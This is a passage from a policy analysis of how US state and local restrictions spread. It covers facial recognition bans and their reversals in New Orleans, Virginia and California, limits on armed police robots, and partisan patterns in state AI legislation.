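
### Why the bans stopped spreading

By March 2023, 21 local governments had passed a ban on facial recognition at some point, according to Governing's *How Should Government Regulate Emerging Technology?*. The Security Industry Association's *Guide to State and Local Laws on Facial Recognition Technology* (2025) counted 23 localities with laws on the technology in December 2025, including laws that only set conditions, so few places can have added bans between the two dates.

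Mohammed told Vice that police lobbying is especially strong in state legislatures. This pushes campaigners toward cities, where a ban covers fewer agencies. Minneapolis, for example, could not bind the county sheriff, who had facial recognition and often shared resources with the city's police.

Campaigns also lose momentum without a tragedy or proof that the technology has harmed local people. Many officials know little about facial recognition. One New Orleans council member hoped it would help stop illegal trash dumping. In Virginia, Delegate Lashrecse Aird said she needed several years to get other legislators' attention.

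Councils can limit other surveillance tools without banning facial recognition. In September 2026, a Maui County Council committee voted 7 to 1 for safeguards on license plate readers but deferred a bill on facial recognition, which Maui police had not yet deployed, according to Maui Now's *Maui Council panel advances license plate reader bill* (2026).

### Reversals in New Orleans, Virginia and California

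New Orleans banned facial recognition a month after The Lens revealed that the city's police had been using it through state and federal partners, despite years of denials. Homicides then rose, and Mayor LaToya Cantrell and the police asked the council to reconsider. In July 2022, 19 months after the ban, the council voted 4 to 2 to allow searches in violent crime investigations, according to Police Magazine (2022).

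Two weeks later, the council added rules. The proposal would have required a judge to approve each search, but the city's criminal court judges objected that they did not understand the technology well enough. The Lens' *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022) reports that the council replaced the approval requirement with a request that the court join a working group. The council kept a requirement for quarterly reports.

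Virginia changed course even faster. In 2021, after news that Norfolk police had used facial recognition without most city leaders' knowledge, Aird proposed requiring local government approval for such use. Senator Ryan McDougle, a Republican, strengthened her bill into a ban on direct use by local and campus police, and it passed easily. The state police could still run searches for local departments. Scott Surovell, a Democratic senator, said legislators had not examined the amendments enough, and he sponsored a 2022 law that allowed searches for specified purposes. Republicans had won the governorship and the House between the two laws, but the reversal was not simply partisan, since a Democrat sponsored the law that replaced a Republican's ban.

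In California, a 2019 law barred police from using facial recognition with body cameras for three years. A bid to renew it failed by two votes, and the law expired in January 2023. Assemblymember Phil Ting, the law's sponsor, then proposed letting police use the technology under conditions. *Progress in the Fight Against Face Surveillance* (Cagle, 2023) describes the ACLU of Northern California's campaign to defeat that bill, which the group saw as permission for mass surveillance. A similar bill died in 2024, the third that California had rejected in five years, according to *Once again, California refused to endorse face surveillance* (Cramer-Mowder, 2024).

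California therefore has neither the ban that civil liberties groups want nor the conditions on use that they consider too weak. Democrats controlled the state government throughout, so party control alone did not produce a restriction.

### Solved crimes, wrongful arrests and tracking

Police and vendors defend facial recognition by pointing to the crimes it has helped solve. The Security Industry Association credits it with helping police find missing children, sexual predators and human traffickers. Such examples show that the technology can help, but they don't establish how often it does.

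*Governing* reports that after the 2022 change in New Orleans, police received approval for 10 searches, four of which returned possible matches. In two of those cases, officers identified the person and made an arrest or obtained a warrant. They did so through further investigation or a separate inquiry into a related crime, so it is unclear how much the software contributed.

Police also argue that people make the same mistakes. Shaun Ferguson, then the New Orleans police superintendent, pointed out in 2020 that members of the public had wrongly identified people from photos in the media.

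Civil liberties groups reply that the software can cause witnesses to make mistakes. It picks out people who look like the suspect, so a witness who sees one of them in a lineup may choose that person. Yu and Wessler's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* lists 14 people whom police wrongfully arrested after a false match, and says tainted lineups contributed to at least seven of the cases. One of the 14, Kimberlee Williams, spent six months in jail over bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited.

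Accuracy tests may miss some errors. Virginia requires facial recognition software to score at least 98 percent for accuracy in federal tests, but those tests use clear photographs. Governing cites a law review article on an algorithm that did well with mugshots but had a false positive rate of 7.1 percent with pictures like those from surveillance cameras.

Tracking is another concern, and greater accuracy would make it worse. Project NOLA, a private group in New Orleans, runs about 5,000 cameras, some of which can recognize faces. Its operators can alert police when someone on a watch list appears, or find recordings of a person from the past 30 days. Stanley (2026), in *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law*, says officers secretly used the system for two years. He says emails show them still sending it photos in November 2025, after an announced pause.

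Anne Kirkpatrick, the current New Orleans police superintendent, asked the city council in 2025 to permit live alerts. The sponsor of an ordinance to expand facial recognition withdrew it that August, saying it needed more study, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025).

Groups such as EFF want a ban on facial recognition, while others would accept its use with warrants and other conditions. Their central disagreement is whether the main problem is false matches or tracking. Better software and a rule against relying on a match alone could solve much of the problem of false matches, but they would not help with tracking.

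### How states replaced bans with conditions

Washington's legislature was early to consider replacing a proposed moratorium on government use of facial recognition with a narrower limit. Members proposed the moratorium in 2019. Hrick and Heydari report in *The Growing World of Face Recognition Legislation* that a substitute for one of the bills dropped it and only barred police from treating a match as the sole basis for probable cause.

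Washington Governor Jay Inslee signed a law on government use of facial recognition on March 31, 2020. Agencies must use software that outsiders can test for accuracy. Insurance Journal's *Washington Governor Signs Facial Recognition Law Curbing Use* (2020) reports that they also need a warrant except in emergencies, but this requirement applies to ongoing surveillance and real-time identification, not to every search with a photo. Microsoft, which is based in the state, supported the law, and its sponsor, Senator Joe Nguyen, worked for the company. Some civil rights groups wanted a ban, but the law let vendors keep selling to the government under common rules.

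Other states have also set conditions on the use of facial recognition. The table shows the rules in force at the end of 2024, as listed in Laperruque's *Status of State Laws on Facial Recognition Surveillance* (2025).

| Condition on police | States |
|---|---|
| Warrant, probable cause or court order | Maine, Massachusetts, Montana, Utah |
| Serious crimes only | Illinois, Maine, Maryland, Montana, Utah, Vermont |
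| Disclosure to defendants | Colorado, Maryland, Montana, New Jersey, Washington |
| Testing and accuracy standards | Colorado, Virginia |
| A match cannot be the only basis for an arrest | Alabama, Colorado, Maine, Maryland, Montana, Virginia, Washington |
| Limits on use with body cameras only | Minnesota, New Hampshire, Oregon |

A warrant need not slow ordinary investigations much. If a camera records someone committing a crime, the picture gives police probable cause to identify that person, but they would have no such grounds for identifying everyone at a protest. Montana, however, also allows warrants to identify witnesses, and Laperruque warns that police could use this to identify people who merely stood near a crime at a protest. Utah exempts places such as schools and airports.

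Police usually hide their use of facial recognition, and defendants cannot challenge a match they don't know about. A New Jersey appeals court required disclosure in 2023, and the state supreme court did so in June 2026, according to *In New Jersey, Fair Trials Demand Facial Recognition Disclosure* (Lesley, 2026).

Seven states have two or more of the first five conditions in the table, and each has a different combination. Legislators seem to have borrowed individual rules rather than whole bills. The Policing Project, a research group at New York University, offers states a checklist that includes requiring warrants and limiting facial recognition to serious felonies, but the variety in state laws suggests that no single template has prevailed.

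### Party control and neighboring states

Indiana passed a law in 2025, bringing the number of states with limits to 16, or 15 without New Jersey's court-made rule. Other totals measure different things. The Security Industry Association counted 13 states with laws specifically about facial recognition in December 2025. Michigan Public's *With no federal facial recognition law, states rush to fill void* (2025) gives a total of 23 for laws on companies that collect biometric data, such as face scans.

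The next table sorts the 15 states with statutes by party control in 2026.

| State government in 2026 | States with limits on police use | Share of such governments |
|---|---|---|
| Unified Democratic | Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Maryland, Massachusetts, Oregon, Virginia, Washington | 8 of 16 |
| Unified Republican | Alabama, Indiana, Montana, New Hampshire, Utah | 5 of 23 |
| Divided | Minnesota, Vermont | 2 of 11 |

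Democratic states are more likely to have limits, but the evidence for a partisan effect is modest. If the 13 laws in the 39 states with unified governments had been distributed at random among those states, Democratic states would have had at least eight of them about 7 percent of the time. Some states passed their laws under different party control. Republican governments passed the warrant requirements in Montana and Utah, which are among the strictest rules. As with drones, limits on police appeal to some legislators in both parties.

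A state's neighbors seem to matter little to whether it has a facial recognition statute. In 41 percent of pairs of bordering states, one state has a statute and the other doesn't, compared with 44 percent of all pairs among the 48 contiguous states. Geary's C is therefore about 0.93, which indicates much less clustering than the 0.77 for autonomous vehicle deployment laws.

Congress has not set national rules for police use of facial recognition or stopped states from setting their own, but new state limits have become less common. In 2026, New Hampshire's House killed a bill to require warrants, as Citizens Count's *HB 1283 (2026)* (2026) records, and a bill to restrict police use failed in Hawaii.

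### Wrongful arrests as focusing events

Wrongful arrests cannot explain the first bans, because seven cities had already acted when Detroit police held Robert Williams in January 2020. His was the first such case to become public. The sponsor of Somerville's ban said he was responding to research on bias and to the technology's spread without public debate. In New Orleans and Virginia, the discovery that police were using facial recognition, rather than a known false arrest, prompted the restrictions.

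Wrongful arrests also do not predict which states restrict the technology. The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) counts 15 known cases and names 10 states where police were responsible. Of those 10, only Maryland has passed a statewide limit, compared with 14 of the other 40 states. The count is an incomplete measure because people may never learn that a false match led to their arrest.

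But a wrongful arrest can affect policy through the courts. Williams sued, and in a 2024 settlement Detroit's police agreed to find other evidence before placing someone in a photo lineup because of a match. In January 2025, Laperruque urged states to adopt the Detroit rules. Indiana, which borders Michigan, passed its law that spring. It bars police from holding a lineup unless they have evidence against the suspect beyond the software's match (Counsel Stack, *Use of facial recognition technology*, 2026). The timing and content are consistent with Indiana learning from Detroit, though its legislators may have reached the same rule independently.

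## Restrictions on police robots

Restrictions on armed police robots have spread even less than bans on facial recognition. In December 2022, San Francisco barred its police from using robots to kill people, the first city to do so according to EFF. No state appears to have passed a general ban on armed robots. Mintz's *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* (July 2026) called a Massachusetts bill the "farthest-advanced example", and that bill was still in committee at the end of August.

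North Dakota bans lethal weapons on police drones, and California requires police to get local approval for armed robots. *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* (Guariglia, 2026) therefore goes slightly too far in saying that no laws protect Americans from armed police drones and robots. The table lists the main proposals that cover ground robots.

| Place and year | Rule for police | Outcome |
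|---|---|---|
| California, 2021 | Local approval for military equipment, including robots | Enacted |
| New York City, 2021 | No armed robots | Not enacted before San Francisco's ban |
| San Francisco, 2022 | No deadly force by robot | Adopted |
| California, 2024 | Armed robots only for explosives and, in emergencies, destroying property | Vetoed |
| Massachusetts, 2023–2026 | Similar to California's 2024 bill, plus warrants and public reports | Passed the House in 2026, then stalled in the Senate |
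| New York State, 2025 | Similar to the Massachusetts bill | Not enacted by July 2026 |
| Montana, 2025 | No armed robots | Not enacted by March 2025 |
| Rhode Island, 2025 | No robot dogs or drones, armed or not | Not enacted by March 2025 |

### Dallas and the New York robot dog

In July 2016, a gunman in Dallas killed five police officers and barricaded himself. When negotiations failed, police killed him with an explosive delivered by a bomb-disposal robot. This was the first time police had killed a suspect with a robot, according to *San Francisco police approved to deploy 'killer robots'* (Har and Lauer, 2022). American police have not done so since, according to the Policing Project's *Force*, part of a model law on police robots.

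In March 2021, almost five years after the killing, a New York City councilmember proposed what Wood, in *A New York City Councilmember has proposed the first bill*, describes as probably the country's first bill on armed police robots. It would have barred the city's police from using or threatening to use an armed robot, or from using any robot in a way likely to kill.

That bill followed an outcry over an unarmed robot. New York's police had leased Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, and reportedly sent it to a home invasion in the Bronx. The police ended the $94,000 contract early because of the public reaction. Human Rights Watch's *Don't Arm Robots in Policing* (2021) urged officials elsewhere to copy the bill, but the council had not passed it by the time San Francisco acted. In 2023, the police signed a new contract for Spot worth about $750,000.

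An unarmed robot prompted a bill, although the fatal bombing in Dallas had not. The man killed there had just murdered five officers, so few politicians would have wanted to use his death to argue for a restriction. By 2021, after the protests over George Floyd's killing, campaigners against police surveillance and military equipment were ready to use a much smaller incident.

### How San Francisco reversed itself

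San Francisco took up the question because California's AB 481, passed in 2021, requires police to list their military equipment and say what they use it for. California Senate Committee on Public Safety's *AB 2681* (2024) explains that the city council or county board must approve the equipment and give the public a chance to comment. AB 481 covers remotely piloted ground vehicles even if they are unarmed, so San Francisco's police needed approval for a policy on their robots.

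San Francisco's police wanted permission to use robots for deadly force in extreme situations. They said they had no plans to arm the robots with guns but wanted to be able to attach explosives, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2681* (2024). EFF warned before the vote that police tend to start using equipment meant for emergencies in ordinary situations. Police in neighboring Oakland had already asked to use robots armed with shotguns in some circumstances, but dropped the idea in October 2022 after a public outcry.

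On November 29, the Board of Supervisors approved the policy 8 to 3. Police Chief William Scott called robots a "last resort option" in the San Francisco Police Department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022). Two opponents on the board, Dean Preston and Hillary Ronen, held a rally outside City Hall on December 5. About a hundred people came, according to San Francisco Bay View's *SFPD’s killer robots are off the table for now*.

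The next day, the supervisors voted unanimously to temporarily ban deadly force by robots, according to Fortune's *San Francisco says actually, nevermind that plan to have killer robots* (2022). They also sent the question back to a committee. Police Magazine's *San Francisco Officials Change Mind, Prohibit Use of Deadly Force* (2022) reported that Supervisor Gordon Mar, who had supported the policy a week earlier, had grown "increasingly uncomfortable" with the precedent it would set for other cities. Mar changed his vote partly because of the influence San Francisco might have on later adopters, a motive not covered by the usual focus of diffusion studies on whether officials look at earlier adopters.

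AB 481 made the supervisors decide in public whether police could use lethal robots. The law itself banned nothing, and the supervisors first used it to authorize the robots. Where no such law exists, police can arm a robot without asking anyone, as they did in Dallas, and opponents may learn of it only afterward.

It is unclear whether other states have copied AB 481's approval requirement. The robot bills in Massachusetts, New York, Montana and Rhode Island set statewide limits instead of leaving the decision to local officials, as AB 481 does. Cities can adopt a similar requirement without a state law by using the optional addition on military equipment in the ACLU's model surveillance ordinance.

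### Manufacturers in favor of a ban

In October 2022, Boston Dynamics and five other robotics companies published an open letter promising not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others to do so. They also promised to review customers' plans for weapons "when possible". The companies were responding to online videos of people attaching guns, flamethrowers and grenades to purchased robots.

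Boston Dynamics then sought laws to the same effect. It sponsored California's AB 2681, which would have banned making, selling or operating an armed robot. Police could have used one only to dispose of explosives or, when someone's life was in immediate danger, to destroy property. The Senate committee noted that the bill would have prohibited what police did in Dallas.

California's AB 2681 passed the Assembly 71 to 0, and the committee knew of no opponents in June 2024. Legislators dealt with most of the other objections. The committee had worried that the ban might cover *BattleBots*, a contest in which armed robots fight each other, but the final version exempted robot competitions, academic research and film props (CalMatters, *AB 2681*, 2024). The final version also cut the fine from $1,000–$5,000 to $100–$2,000.

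Police groups waited until the last minute to object that California's AB 2681 had no general exception for them, according to Audacy's *Gov. Newsom vetoes killer drone ban bill*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 22. In his *AB 2681 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he supported its aim but said police sometimes use robots to deploy "less-lethal force" against armed people who have barricaded themselves. Akilah Weber, who wrote the bill, said she felt "blindsided" by the late opposition and planned to try again, according to DroneXL's *California Governor Vetoes Ban on Armed Police Drones* (2024).

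### The Massachusetts bill

In September 2023, Representative Lindsay Sabadosa and Senator Michael Moore filed a similar bill in Massachusetts, where Boston Dynamics is based. The company and the ACLU of Massachusetts endorsed it. Bloomberg Government's *Killer Robots Targeted in Statehouses From Boston to Sacramento* (2024) reported that by August 2024 the bill was awaiting final approval. It did not become law, and the sponsors tried again in the next session.

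The Massachusetts Legislature's May 2026 version, *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2026), is much harsher than California's bill. A first conviction for making, selling, possessing or operating an armed robot would carry at least 18 months in custody. The bill would also bar anyone from using a robot, armed or not, to threaten, criminally harass or physically restrain a person.

Its exceptions for police are about as narrow as California's were. Police would need a warrant to send an armed robot onto private property wherever an officer would need one to enter, and would have to report every use. Anyone harmed by a violation could sue.

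The House passed the bill 155 to 1 on May 20, 2026, and it went to the Senate's budget committee the next day. Mintz thought it would probably need to pass before formal sessions ended on July 31. LegiScan's *MA H5444* (2026) still listed the bill in that committee at the end of August.

The bills share enough wording to suggest a common source. The California and Massachusetts texts both define a robotic device as one that "operates at a distance from its operator or supervisor based on commands" or sensor data, and both include "kinetic impact projectiles, weaponized lasers" in their lists of weapons. Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots* quotes the sponsors of New York's 2025 bill as writing that arming such robots "raises new risks of harm and serious ethical issues". The same words appear in the companies' 2022 letter.

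Boston Dynamics supported all three bills, so its staff may have supplied the language, but legislators could also have borrowed it from one another. If the company did circulate a model bill, that bill has not yet led to a law. The link that Hansen and colleagues found between model bills and adoption may not apply here, because they studied only policies that had spread to some extent.

### Why manufacturers would want the restriction

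Boston Dynamics says armed robots threaten public acceptance of the technology. A frightening video of someone else's modified robot could put off the company's customers, and its own promises cannot prevent such videos. The company also hopes the law will "bring stability to an emerging market".

The ban would have little effect on the company, because its terms of sale already forbid customers to arm its robots and the bills exempt work under military contracts. It would affect competitors more if they wanted to sell armed robots to police. Ghost Robotics, which did not sign the 2022 letter, has built a rifle-carrying robot for the military, according to the ACLU of San Diego.

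A limited ban may also reduce demand for a broader one. Rhode Island's bill would have stopped police from acquiring any robot dogs, so Boston Dynamics would have lost customers. Microsoft may have supported Washington State's facial recognition law for a similar reason.

Massachusetts came closer than most states to passing a ban, even though it has a large robotics industry and states are expected to avoid restricting industries they depend on. Its leading robotics company was asking for the law, so legislators had little reason to fear losing the company.

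### Possible reasons for the slow spread

One explanation is that police rarely use armed robots, so there are few incidents and few victims to testify. This may better explain why the Massachusetts Senate let the bill wait than why anyone would vote against it. Legislators have still voted for restrictions, by 71 to 0 and 155 to 1, and states passed drone warrant laws in 2013, when few police departments had drones.

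A lack of organized advocates is also only a partial explanation. The ACLU, EFF and Human Rights Watch have campaigned against armed police robots, and the Policing Project offers a model moratorium. In California and Massachusetts, a manufacturer also sided with civil liberties groups. Weak campaigns could explain why many other states have not considered a bill, but not why these two failed to enact one.

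The evidence for police opposition is more direct. California's bill lost no votes in either chamber, and the reason Newsom gave for vetoing it matched the police groups' complaint. The main dispute is over less-lethal weapons such as stun guns and chemical irritants. Supporters of arming robots with these weapons argue that officers can then keep their distance and avoid firing a gun. The Policing Project's concerns include misfires, hacking and the possibility that officers will use force more readily against someone they see only on a screen.

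The restrictions that passed avoided this dispute. San Francisco banned only deadly force, and North Dakota's legislators narrowed their drone bill to cover only lethal weapons after police lobbied them. California's failed bill also covered less-lethal weapons. Two successes are not much evidence, but they suggest that police opposition may weaken a restriction rather than stop it if legislators are willing to compromise.

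Voluntary pledges could also make a law seem unnecessary. In 2022, the police technology company Axon proposed putting Tasers on drones to stop school shootings, then paused development after a national backlash. The pause removed the most prominent product a law might have targeted. EFF argues that such restraint is unreliable because whether police arm drones now depends more on companies' ethics than on legislation.

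In June 2026, EFF pointed to two signs that this restraint was weakening. Adam Bry, the chief executive of Skydio, a major supplier of police drones, had called it "misguided" for companies to ban certain uses of their products. He was discussing military customers, but EFF worried that companies might take the same attitude toward police. Another company, Campus Guardian Angel, planned to use schools in Georgia and Florida to test drones that can crash into an attacker or spray irritants. Boston Dynamics, however, used its pledge to argue for legislation, so pledges do not always take the place of laws.

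### Why studies of successful policies cannot settle it

Many diffusion studies, including DellaVigna and Kim's model and Mallinson and Jansa's test, leave out stalled policies, so they cannot show which of these explanations is right. Suppose researchers want to know whether police opposition keeps restrictions from spreading. The table shows two invented sets of policies.

| | Opposed by police | Not opposed by police |
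|---|---|---|
| Opposition matters | 5 of 50 spread | 25 of 50 spread |
| Opposition makes no difference | 5 of 10 spread | 25 of 50 spread |

In the first row, opposition cuts a policy's chance of spreading from 50 percent to 10 percent. In the second, the chance is 50 percent with or without opposition. But a database containing only policies that spread would look the same in both cases, with five opposed policies and 25 unopposed ones. Telling the cases apart requires data on policies that didn't spread. The same problem arises with rare use, weak campaigns and company pledges.

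Limiting the data to successes can also hide the effect of opposition. A restriction that spreads despite police opposition probably has some unusual advantage, such as a shocking incident or support from both parties. Among the successes, opposed restrictions may therefore spread as fast as unopposed ones.

Adding armed-robot bills to the data would not be enough to separate the explanations, because rare use, police opposition and company pledges all occur together in this case. Researchers would need a sample of introduced bills, including those that failed, in which these conditions vary. For example, among restrictions on rarely used police equipment, they could compare those that police opposed with similar ones that police accepted.

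## Which American states pass AI laws

The states that propose the most AI laws are often not the states that pass the most. New York, New Jersey and California have introduced the most AI bills, while Texas, Maryland and Georgia have passed the most AI laws. Researchers can make this comparison because databases of AI legislation include bills that failed. Studies reach different conclusions about the influence of party control and of neighboring states that have adopted AI laws, largely because they cover different years and count different things.

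### The first AI laws, 2018 to 2022

Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024) conducted the most detailed statistical study, *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, which covers the years before ChatGPT made AI a popular subject for legislators. They used a National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) database that listed 181 AI bills from 2018 to 2022, 27 of which became law. They ran an event history analysis of when each state passed its first AI law and a separate analysis of when states introduced bills.

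| Condition | Passing a first AI law | Introducing AI bills |
|---|---|---|
| Higher unemployment | Less likely | Less likely |
| Higher inflation | Less likely | Less likely |
| Unified Democratic government | More likely (weak evidence) | No clear effect |
| Higher vote for Trump | No clear effect | Less likely |
| Bordering state has an AI law | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Ideologically similar state has an AI law | No clear effect | No clear effect |

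The evidence on Democratic government is weak because its *p*-value was below 0.10 but not below the usual 0.05.

Parinandi and colleagues suggest that legislators avoid AI when the economy is weak because voters associate it with job losses. But unemployment peaked in 2020, when the pandemic also cut short many legislative sessions. Inflation is a national figure with one value per year, so its effect is hard to separate from other nationwide changes. In some of their models of individual votes, however, legislators were more likely to vote for AI bills when the economy was weak.

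The absence of a neighbor effect is also uncertain. Mallinson and Jansa found that estimates of neighbor effects are unstable until a policy has about 20 adopters. At most 25 states had adopted one of the 27 laws by 2022, since Colorado and Illinois each passed more than one.

Parinandi and colleagues examined 32 final votes on AI bills between 2019 and 2022 and found that they became more partisan. At first, AI bills divided the parties less than other bills did, but by 2022 they divided them more. The split was over consumer protection, such as rules against discrimination by algorithms. On those bills, the researchers estimated the chance of a yes vote at 99.8 percent for a Democrat and 84 percent for a Republican. They found no clear party difference on other AI bills, many of which promoted economic development.

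### States that introduce bills and states that pass them

Studies of bills find a stronger link with Democratic politics. *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), written for the Brookings Institution, a think tank, examined 385 bills using qualitative comparative analysis, the method Nelson used for drone rules in California cities. This method measures how much of an outcome each combination of conditions covers. In a simple version, if ten states introduce many bills and six of them are rich and have Democratic governors, that combination covers 60 percent.

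| Many AI bills | Few AI bills |
|---|---|
| Democratic-leaning voters and a younger population | Republican-leaning voters |
| High income and a Democratic governor | An older population and low income |
| | An older population and a Republican governor |

California, Illinois, Maryland, New Jersey, New York and Washington fit both descriptions in the left column. Denford and colleagues conclude that some states lack the money and expertise to write AI bills, while others oppose regulation on principle. Their method does not test whether a pattern could be due to chance, and they did not include neighboring states among the conditions.

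A state's count of AI bills also partly reflects how much legislation the state produces overall. Langehennig (2025), in *The Politics of AI Innovation in the US States*, counted AI bills in 43 states and found many in California, New York and Massachusetts, whose legislatures are among the most professional, meaning well staffed and well paid. Democrats controlled six of the ten most professional legislatures, so bill counts alone cannot separate the effect of party from that of professionalism. Texas had the seventh-highest number of AI bills but ranked 24th for professionalism.

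*Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills*, a companion study by Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026), found four combinations associated with bills not passing. One was high income with Democratic-leaning voters, much like the states that introduce the most bills. The researchers speculate that technology companies in these states persuade legislators to stall. The other three were a weak business environment, a workforce with few technical skills, and a Democratic governor in a Republican-leaning state. Most of the bills were still pending in October 2025, so some of those counted as not passed may only have been slow.

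Bills on government institutions and oversight passed at the highest rate. States had enacted 44 of 114 (39 percent), compared with about 16 percent of transparency bills and an even smaller share of bills protecting individuals. A state can therefore pass many AI laws that do little to restrict AI.

UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle* reports preliminary results for a longer period, 2020 to 2025. Researchers there identified 1,116 AI bills introduced in those years, of which 175 became law. Texas, Maryland and Georgia together passed 43 of these laws, about a quarter, while California was not in the top ten. Republicans control Texas and Georgia, and Democrats control Maryland.

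### Whether neighboring states matter

Unlike Parinandi and colleagues, the UC Davis researchers found that a state was significantly more likely to pass AI laws if its neighbors had done so. Influence between neighbors may have grown after 2022, when there were more laws to copy. But the national surge in AI laws could produce this result even if neighbors didn't influence each other.

Suppose that each state has a 10 percent chance of passing an AI law in an early year and a 60 percent chance in a later one, whatever its neighbors do. For a state with four neighbors, the chance that at least one of them passes a law is

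1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34 in the early year, and 1 − 0.4⁴ ≈ 0.97 in the later one

If a researcher combines the two years, 47 percent of states with an active neighbor pass a law, compared with 12 percent of the others. Neighbors therefore appear to quadruple the chance of adoption, even though they have no effect. Parinandi and colleagues included a term for the year to guard against this. The UC Davis finding will be more convincing if it remains after a similar control is added.

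Counting all AI laws together can also make one state appear to follow another when their laws have little in common, as when one sets up an AI task force and its neighbor then bans deepfakes. Testing laws on a single subject is more informative. By September 2026, 12 states had laws on companion chatbots, which hold humanlike conversations and can form ongoing relationships with users. Among the 48 contiguous states, there were eight pairs of neighbors in which both states had such a law, compared with about five expected if the adopters had been scattered at random. Chance could easily produce a difference that small.

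### What counts as an AI law

Estimates of how many AI laws states passed in 2025 range from 20 to 159. The highest is from New York University's Center on Technology Policy, whose director reports it in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026). MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* gives a similar total, while the Cato Institute's *States Remain AI Regulatory Leader* cites a lower one from the National Conference of State Legislatures. The lowest is from the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI*, which covers only bills that could affect how private companies develop or use AI.

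| Count for 2025 | Bills introduced | Laws passed |
|---|---|---|
| Brennen | Not given | 159, in 46 states |
| MultiState | 1,208 | 144 |
| NCSL | More than 1,000 | About 100, in 38 states |
| Future of Privacy Forum | 210, in 42 states | 20 |

The broad counts include budget items, study groups and laws on self-driving cars. The underlying data can also be unreliable, since the UC Davis researchers found that nearly 400 of about 1,500 bills in NCSL's database had nothing to do with AI. Parinandi and colleagues used an earlier version of that database, and the bills they studied include a Utah law promoting partnerships between universities and companies.

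The definition also affects which states lead. In MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), only 26 of the 136 laws counted by November 2025 placed specific duties on private companies or professionals that develop or use AI. California passed eight of the 26, Texas four, Maryland one and Georgia none.

Party control matters more under this narrower definition. The table compares the states that passed any AI law in the first half of 2026, according to Brennen, with those that passed at least one of MultiState's 26 laws in 2025. It counts Nebraska, whose legislature is officially nonpartisan, as Republican.

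| State government | Any AI law, January–June 2026 | Duties on private developers or users, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Unified Democratic | 11 of 16 | 8 of 15 |
| Unified Republican | 14 of 23 | 4 of 23 |
| Divided | 4 of 11 | 1 of 12 |

Democratic and Republican governments were about equally likely to pass some kind of AI law, but Democratic ones were three times as likely to place duties on the private sector. If the 12 states with unified governments in the last column had been chosen at random, the chance of at least eight being Democratic would have been about 2 percent.

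States passed AI laws slightly more slowly in 2026. They had passed 109 by July 1, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025, and the number of states passing them fell from 39 to 29. Brennen suggests that federal attempts to block state laws may have discouraged some legislatures. But Montana, Nevada, North Dakota and Texas hold regular sessions only in odd years, which could account for a drop of four states. California, which usually acts late in the year, has since passed several laws.

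### How AI bills become partisan

Votes on AI became more partisan, but the roll calls don't show why. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff looked for reasons in legislative debates and a survey of 129 state legislators conducted in late 2021 and early 2022. Legislators of both parties shared some general concerns. About two-thirds wanted to start regulating AI immediately, and 73 percent considered its social and ethical risks a major concern.

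Democratic and Republican legislators disagreed more about how to regulate AI and about particular uses. Two-thirds of Democrats preferred formal government regulation, compared with 38 percent of Republicans. Asked about police use of AI, 51 percent of Democrats but only 18 percent of Republicans thought the risks outweighed the benefits. For autonomous vehicles, the figures were 28 and 31 percent. These answers fit the bipartisan votes for many autonomous vehicle laws, but not the Republican support for limits on police drones and facial recognition. Only about 2 percent of the legislators invited took part, so these figures are rough.

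Jacobson and colleagues then traced how four sets of rules passed.

| State and year | Subject | Main requirement | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Software that assesses defendants before trial | Public access to how it works | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019 | AI analysis of job interview videos | Notice and consent | Bipartisan |
| Illinois, 2021 | The same | Reports on applicants' race and ethnicity | Some Republicans opposed |
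| Colorado, 2021 | Insurance pricing | Testing for discrimination | Party line |
| Colorado, 2022 | Facial recognition | Pause on new purchases by police and schools, with interim rules | Republicans divided |

According to the paper, four things can trigger a partisan split: how supporters define the problem, which policy tool they choose, who lobbies, and which existing policy area the bill becomes part of. Idaho's bill originally required proof that the software was free of bias. After opponents disputed that racial bias was a problem, the Republican sponsor emphasized secrecy instead, and legislators dropped the requirement. In Illinois, a notice rule won wide support, but a later requirement to report race and ethnicity drew Republican opposition even though it carried no penalties.

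Lobbying by established industries can also win Republican votes for regulation. A trade group for bail insurers helped write Idaho's bill, because software that led courts to release more defendants without bail would have reduced its members' business. In Colorado, ten insurance associations opposed the pricing bill, and Republicans united against it. The next year, six academics supported the facial recognition bill and only two industry witnesses testified against it.

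The study calls the choice of a favorable policy area "subsystem shopping". Colorado's facial recognition bill covered schools as well as police, which helped keep it from becoming only a dispute about crime. The study predicts that subsystem shopping will become harder as AI companies lobby more effectively and the parties settle their positions. Its cases are all laws that passed, so it cannot show how often a partisan split killed a bill.

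### Chatbots, deepfakes and other shared subjects

Recent laws suggest that AI as a whole has not become partisan, although some subjects have. Of the 136 laws in MultiState's 2025 count, 65 concerned deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio of real people. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026) found that 38 states had passed deepfake laws between 2023 and 2025. Only 27 states lacked a unified Republican government in 2025, so at least 11 of the 38 had one. Most deepfake laws concern sexual images or election advertising. They usually punish the person who misuses AI rather than regulating the company that made it, which may make them easier for Republicans to support.

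Chatbot laws regulate companies, yet states controlled by either party have passed them. California and New York, both under Democratic control, passed the first companion chatbot laws in 2025. Brennen counts six Democratic and eight Republican state governments that passed similar laws in the first half of 2026. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) has a stricter count, with six new Democratic states but only four Republican ones (Georgia, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska). Even by that count, ten of the 48 remaining states passed such laws within a year, a slightly faster start than drone warrant laws had in 2013.

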